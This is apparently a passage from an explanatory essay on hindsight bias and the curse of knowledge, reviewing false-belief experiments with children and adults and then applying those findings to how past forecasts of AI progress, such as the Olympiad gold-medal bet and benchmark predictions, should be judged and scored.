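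Many psychologists have taken the younger children's answers to mean that they do not yet understand false beliefs. But children also learn during the test where the ball is, so they might understand that Sally is mistaken and still have trouble ignoring what they know. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) studied 230 children aged 3 to 6. When the task did not require them to overcome the curse of knowledge, younger children were as likely to pass as older ones.

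In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom looked for a similar effect in adults. Participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each container.

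People who knew that the violin was in the red container gave Vicki a 34 percent chance of looking there first, compared with 23 percent from people who knew only that Denise had moved it to another container. The first group also gave her a lower chance of looking in the blue container, 59 percent compared with 71. Each group had about 50 people. Knowing that the violin was in a purple container, which stood somewhere else, made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge interferes when it points to a plausible place for Vicki to look.

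Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of the experiment with 3,074 people in total. In six of the seven, people who knew the violin was in the red container gave it a higher probability than the uninformed group did, but the average effect was d = 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original. The difference between people who knew it was in the red container and those who knew it was in the purple one fell from 0.65 to 0.24. In the combined data, knowledge did not significantly reduce the probability people gave to the blue container.

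Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt call this a failure to replicate, because the original groups were too small to detect such small effects reliably. FORRT's entry for the violin study lists another failed replication, from a collection of student projects. The combined results of the seven experiments are still hard to attribute to chance, so adults' knowledge may have a small effect on this task.

It is less clear that the effect comes from failing to set knowledge aside. In one of the seven experiments, people who knew the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one a higher probability than the uninformed group did. So did people who read only that Denise had rearranged the containers. Neither group had any reason to think the violin was in the red container.

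### Are the same people prone to both?

If the two biases share a cause, people's errors on different tasks should also correlate. Bernstein, Atance and colleagues (2007), in *Hindsight Bias and Developing Theories of Mind*, looked for this correlation in two experiments, each with 72 children aged 3 to 5. In one task, the experimenter made an object gradually clearer by removing sheets that hid it. The children first identified objects themselves as the sheets came off. Later they saw each object in advance and judged when Ernie, a puppet who had not seen it, would recognize it. They thought Ernie would recognize the objects earlier than they had.

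Children who showed more of this bias did worse on a set of tests that mostly involved false beliefs. Across the two experiments, the correlations were between −0.31 and −0.39, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlations remained after the researchers controlled for age, language ability and inhibition.

Inhibition did not seem to explain the link. In the first experiment, children who were better at suppressing an automatic response, such as saying "day" when shown a picture of the sun, were no less biased. In the second, better inhibition was associated with less bias for only one combination of tests. However, the inhibition tests hardly correlated with each other, so they may have measured the ability poorly.

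Later studies did not find the link between hindsight bias and false-belief errors. In 2016, Begeer and colleagues gave children aged 3 to 13 computer versions of similar tasks and found no correlation. Bernstein (2021), in *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning from Preschool to Old Age*, tested people aged 3 to 98. In the hidden-objects task, they judged when an imaginary peer would recognize the objects, although the youngest children used a doll. In the false-belief task, they watched an experimenter bury a toy for one character in a five-foot box of Styrofoam, then move it 14 inches while that character was away. Participants pointed to where the character would look. In other trials, they pointed to where the toy had been at first, which let Bernstein subtract ordinary memory errors.

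Among the 664 people who completed both tasks, the correlation between the two biases was −0.004. It was also close to zero within every age group. The average errors followed different patterns with age:

| Age | Hindsight task: how many sheets too early | False-belief task: inches toward the toy's new place, beyond memory error |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 6–9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10–17 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
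| 18–64 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 65 and over | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Errors on the hindsight task fell during childhood and rose again in old age, as *Hindsight bias from 3 to 95 years of age* (Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2011) had also reported. Bernstein describes false-belief errors as roughly constant. Their averages in the table fall quite steadily with age, but individual scores varied so much that no two age groups differed reliably. Unlike hindsight errors, false-belief errors show no sign of a rise in old age, and Bernstein concluded that the two errors are distinct.

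One limit of this result is the unreliable false-belief measure. Reliability here means how well a person's answers to similar questions agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.86 for the hindsight questions but only 0.52 for the two false-belief questions each person answered. Random error makes correlations look weaker than they are, so with these reliabilities a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.20.

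With 664 people, the margin of error is only about 0.08, so the study should still have detected a correlation of 0.20. But the false-belief score was the difference between two unreliable averages, which probably made it less reliable than either. The result therefore makes a close relationship unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. It is also unclear whether the buried-toy task specifically measures reasoning about beliefs, since Bernstein cites experiments in which adults made similar errors about an outdated photograph.

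A more important limit is that the hindsight task measured the curse of knowledge, in the terms used here, because participants judged what Joe or Molly could see. The correlation of −0.004 is therefore between the curse of knowledge and false-belief reasoning, and it is weak evidence about whether people who misjudge others also misjudge their past selves.

The curse of knowledge and false-belief errors might differ because another person's perspective is harder to work out in some tasks than in others. In the false-belief test, an adult can work out what Sally believes because everyone knows exactly where she left the ball, but nobody can work out exactly when Joe will recognize a half-hidden airplane. The 2007 study made a similar point about hindsight tasks, in which people's original answers are usually closer to hunches than to firm beliefs. This might explain why adults nearly always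 pass the standard false-belief test but still show hindsight bias.

The second experiment of 2007 came closer to comparing past selves with others, because it also used the memory design. Children answered questions such as which of twelve shapes was a rhombus, learned some of the correct answers, and later tried to recall their first answers. The bias in their memories correlated at 0.24 with the bias in their judgments about Ernie. After the researchers adjusted for age and language ability, the correlation was 0.20, which was not statistically significant. With 72 children, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about 0.45.

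Even two measures of the same bias were only moderately related. The two sets of questions about children's own earlier answers correlated at 0.44, and two versions of the Ernie task in the first experiment correlated at 0.43. The correlation of 0.24 between the different kinds of judgment is therefore not as low as it seems. It could reflect a partly shared cause, but the two tasks also used different materials, and the experiment was too small to separate these possibilities.

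## How should old predictions about AI be judged now?

Judging an old forecast about AI involves working out what the forecaster predicted, how likely the event looked given the information available then, and how good the forecaster was. Knowing the outcome can distort all three judgments. If the forecast came true, people may remember a cautious estimate as a confident one and think the result was obvious all along. If it turned out wrong, they may call it foolish even though it was reasonable at the time.

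This is an inference from general psychology. The experiments on hindsight bias were about wars, elections and the sugar content of food. The reviews of AI forecasts discussed here compared predictions with results, but did not test how well people remembered or judged those predictions afterward.

### What did the forecaster predict?

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six hard problems for high-school students. In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal there by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

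On the numbers Christiano used, both he and Yudkowsky expected AI to miss the gold medal. Christiano gave it roughly a one in twelve chance, and Yudkowsky roughly one in six. Christiano had invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, and then decided to treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 percent. It would be easy now to misremember that Yudkowsky predicted the medal and Christiano ruled it out. Christiano also gave a separate forecast of only 4 percent for AI solving the hardest problem. The research group Epoch AI notes in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* that the gold-level systems failed the one very hard problem of 2025.

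The detailed rules of a forecasting question also affect how predictions are judged. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reviews forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems. When a system that could run code scored 84.3 percent, a reader asked whether that counted for a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. A comment there from early 2022 had excluded calculators, but the question's own text apparently had not. People who settle such a point only after seeing the score can choose the interpretation that suits them.

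Forecasters can also be too hard on themselves. *Hurtling through 2026*, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, scores a set of predictions made that January. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a flurry of AI proofs, the forecaster decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then checked and found the result more ambiguous.

*When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan* (Sakakibara and Ozono, 2026) examined how both memories and criteria changed after a failed prophecy. A manga based on its artist's dream had led to a widespread rumor that a disaster would strike on July 5, 2025. Sakakibara and Ozono surveyed 318 adults two days before that date and again five days after it. Their average belief beforehand was 2.18 on a seven-point scale, but afterward they recalled it as 1.89. They also recalled less anxiety and less stockpiling than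 they had reported.

In both surveys, people chose how close to July 5 a disaster would have to come for the prophecy to count as fulfilled, on a five-step scale from the day itself to within a few years. After the date had passed, people whose belief had been relatively strong allowed a slightly longer period, by about a sixth of a step. Their criteria for the location and the number of casualties did not reliably change.

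These effects are small, and only five participants had scored 5 or more for belief. The study also had no group that tried to recall its answers without knowing the prophecy had failed, so some of the drop may have another cause. Someone who predicted an AI breakthrough "by 2025" might be similarly tempted to count one in 2026 as fulfilling the prediction, but the study did not test that.

### How likely did it look at the time?

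In 2021, Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind. Its forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be 12.7 percent in mid-2022 and above 50 percent by 2025. Steinhardt found the forecasts surprisingly bold when they came in because of the 2025 figure. They now look timid because the best score in mid-2022 turned out to be 50.3 percent.

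It would be unfair to judge all the forecasts from the summer of 2022 as if everyone had known about Minerva, a language model that raised the record score on the MATH benchmark from about 7 percent to 50. That summer, a forecasting tournament asked for predictions of the best MATH score in 2024. The superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, at first gave only a 5 percent chance to a score above 55 percent. Minerva's results had appeared close to the deadline for these first forecasts, and Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts in the tournament may have done better partly because they had heard of the results.

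Records from before an event can also show whether a later claim is hindsight. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* called the baseline high and warned that some results might generate hype without being very informative. After the contest, Epoch AI argued that AI had already been performing at about the gold-medal level, so the result was only a small step. Without the earlier article, that argument could pass for hindsight bias. Neither article shows that a gold medal looked likely in 2022.

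The records for matrix multiplication are less precise. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The textbook method has an exponent of 3. The lowest conceivable exponent is 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Many researchers expected the best possible method to have an exponent of 2. In November 2026, however, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

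The day after the proof appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence in 2, and that he had been skeptical. He added that he had no strong argument for a higher number, so he was not claiming much foresight. Still, he reported this memory after the outcome was known, so hindsight bias may have affected it.

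Earlier documents support part of his account. Alman and Li (2026), writing before the proof, say that researchers frequently conjecture an exponent of 2. But Volker Strassen, who in 1969 found the first method faster than the textbook one, had often said that the exponent was above 2, according to Ken Regan's *The Meaning of Omega* (2011). Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reports that when a colleague asked Strassen whether 2 was possible, he answered "no" five times. In the same article, Chris Umans of Caltech says he wants the answer to be 2 because it is beautiful, and admits that scientific and wishful thinking are hard to tell apart.

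None of these records includes a probability. Someone who was 70 percent sure of 2 and someone who was 99 percent sure made very different forecasts, but the records would show only that both expected 2.

The outcome has also produced a new explanation of the past. Maier writes that the proof would explain why decades of methods stalled near 2.37, since the true value is not 2. But 2.37 is also well above 9/4, so the methods stalled before they reached the real limit. In 2021, Quanta Magazine instead attributed the stall to researchers having nearly exhausted one family of methods, which is equally consistent with an exponent of 9/4 or 2.

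Judging an AI prediction that came true fairly also requires comparing it with others that looked just as plausible and failed. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2007 blog post, *Hindsight Bias*, about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a seal lost flexibility in the cold. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals, but to prevent the disaster without hindsight, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals.

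The post describes a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski on whether a city should have guarded against a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought precautions were unnecessary. Of those who also knew a flood had followed, 57 percent called the city negligent, and a warning about hindsight bias lowered this only to 56 percent. Yudkowsky credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, but it comes from the paper Fischhoff wrote alone. A commenter pointed out that the paper Yudkowsky cited does not seem to mention the Gurkhas.

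Since warnings do so little, a person judging an old AI forecast might do better to first explain how things could have gone differently. This too is an inference from other fields.

Asking a language model what was foreseeable does not avoid the problem, because a model trained on text from after the event may have learned the outcome. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) treats forecasting as a good test of models because they cannot have memorized the answers. It measures how well models predict, not whether they can set aside an outcome they have learned. Researchers could test that with the hypothetical design, using models in place of students. They would ask a model about an event in its training data and compare its answers with those of a similar model trained only on earlier text.

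### How good was the forecaster?

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1. A 5 percent forecast scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not.

One such miss does not show poor calibration, which is a mismatch between the probabilities people give and how often the events happen. About one in twenty events given a 5 percent chance should happen. Suppose someone gives 5 percent to each of twenty events and exactly one happens. Their average score is 0.0475, slightly better than the 0.05 for calling all twenty impossible and much better than the 0.25 for giving each 50 percent.

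The 2022 tournament also asked about an Olympiad gold medal. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the 2025 result a 2.3 percent probability and experts in the field 8.6 percent. The table compares these forecasts with those of Christiano and Yudkowsky, although the exact conditions of the two questions may have differed.

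| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score, given that it happened | Brier score if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |

Yudkowsky has the best score, but he would have had the worst if AI had fallen short. Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each result would deserve. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16 percent chance and Christiano had given it 8 percent, so a gold medal would favor Yudkowsky two to one. No gold medal would favor Christiano by only about 1.1 to one, the ratio of 92 percent to 84. When a reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, Christiano agreed that people could reasonably update very little, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

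The tournament provides more evidence than a single bet. Its superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the results on three AI benchmarks: 9.3 percent for MATH, 7.2 percent for MMLU (a collection of multiple-choice exams), and 20.1 percent for QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension). If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the four questions independent, the chance of these three results and the gold medal all happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. With the experts' higher probabilities, it would have been about 1 in 500.

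One mistaken belief about how fast language models were improving could have caused all four misses, so the results are good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress but weaker evidence that they were bad forecasters in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, they were about as accurate as the experts. Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and people's views on long-term risks to humanity, so a good record on AI benchmarks is little help in judging whose fears of catastrophe are justified.

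Allowing for hindsight can go too far and excuse a forecast that was poor even on the information available, so it helps to look at what others predicted at the time. In early 2022, a market that a reader set up on Christiano's bet stood at 58 percent before one trader pushed it down to 40. This shows that a high estimate was possible, but not that it was well founded, because with enough forecasters somebody will be right by luck. Another reader gave 30 percent, which would score better than anyone in the table, but their only reason was an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought.

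A criticism that someone made before the result is better evidence that a forecaster could have known better at the time. In July 2022, Steinhardt wrote that Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5 percent on MMLU for mid-2023 seemed too low, because combining two existing systems would already give about 74.2 percent. The result was far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters expected, even though they had another month to revise their numbers. Steinhardt's own forecast did much better, since he had given a 66 percent chance to a score no higher than the actual result.

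Forecasters underestimated AI in 2022, but they don't always do so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They overestimated progress on a programming benchmark, predicting 88 percent when the result was 80.9.

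The same people expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on old OpenAI data. The review estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, so they also underestimated the growth rate.

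If a forecaster wrote down their reasons in advance, those can be checked as well as the prediction. Steinhardt had listed the improvements he expected to raise the MATH score by mid-2023, and thought they could easily add 14 points. The score rose by 18 points to 69.6 percent, slightly below his median forecast. Most of the improvements on his list had happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data. He judged his reasoning "good but not great", which he could not have concluded from the score alone.
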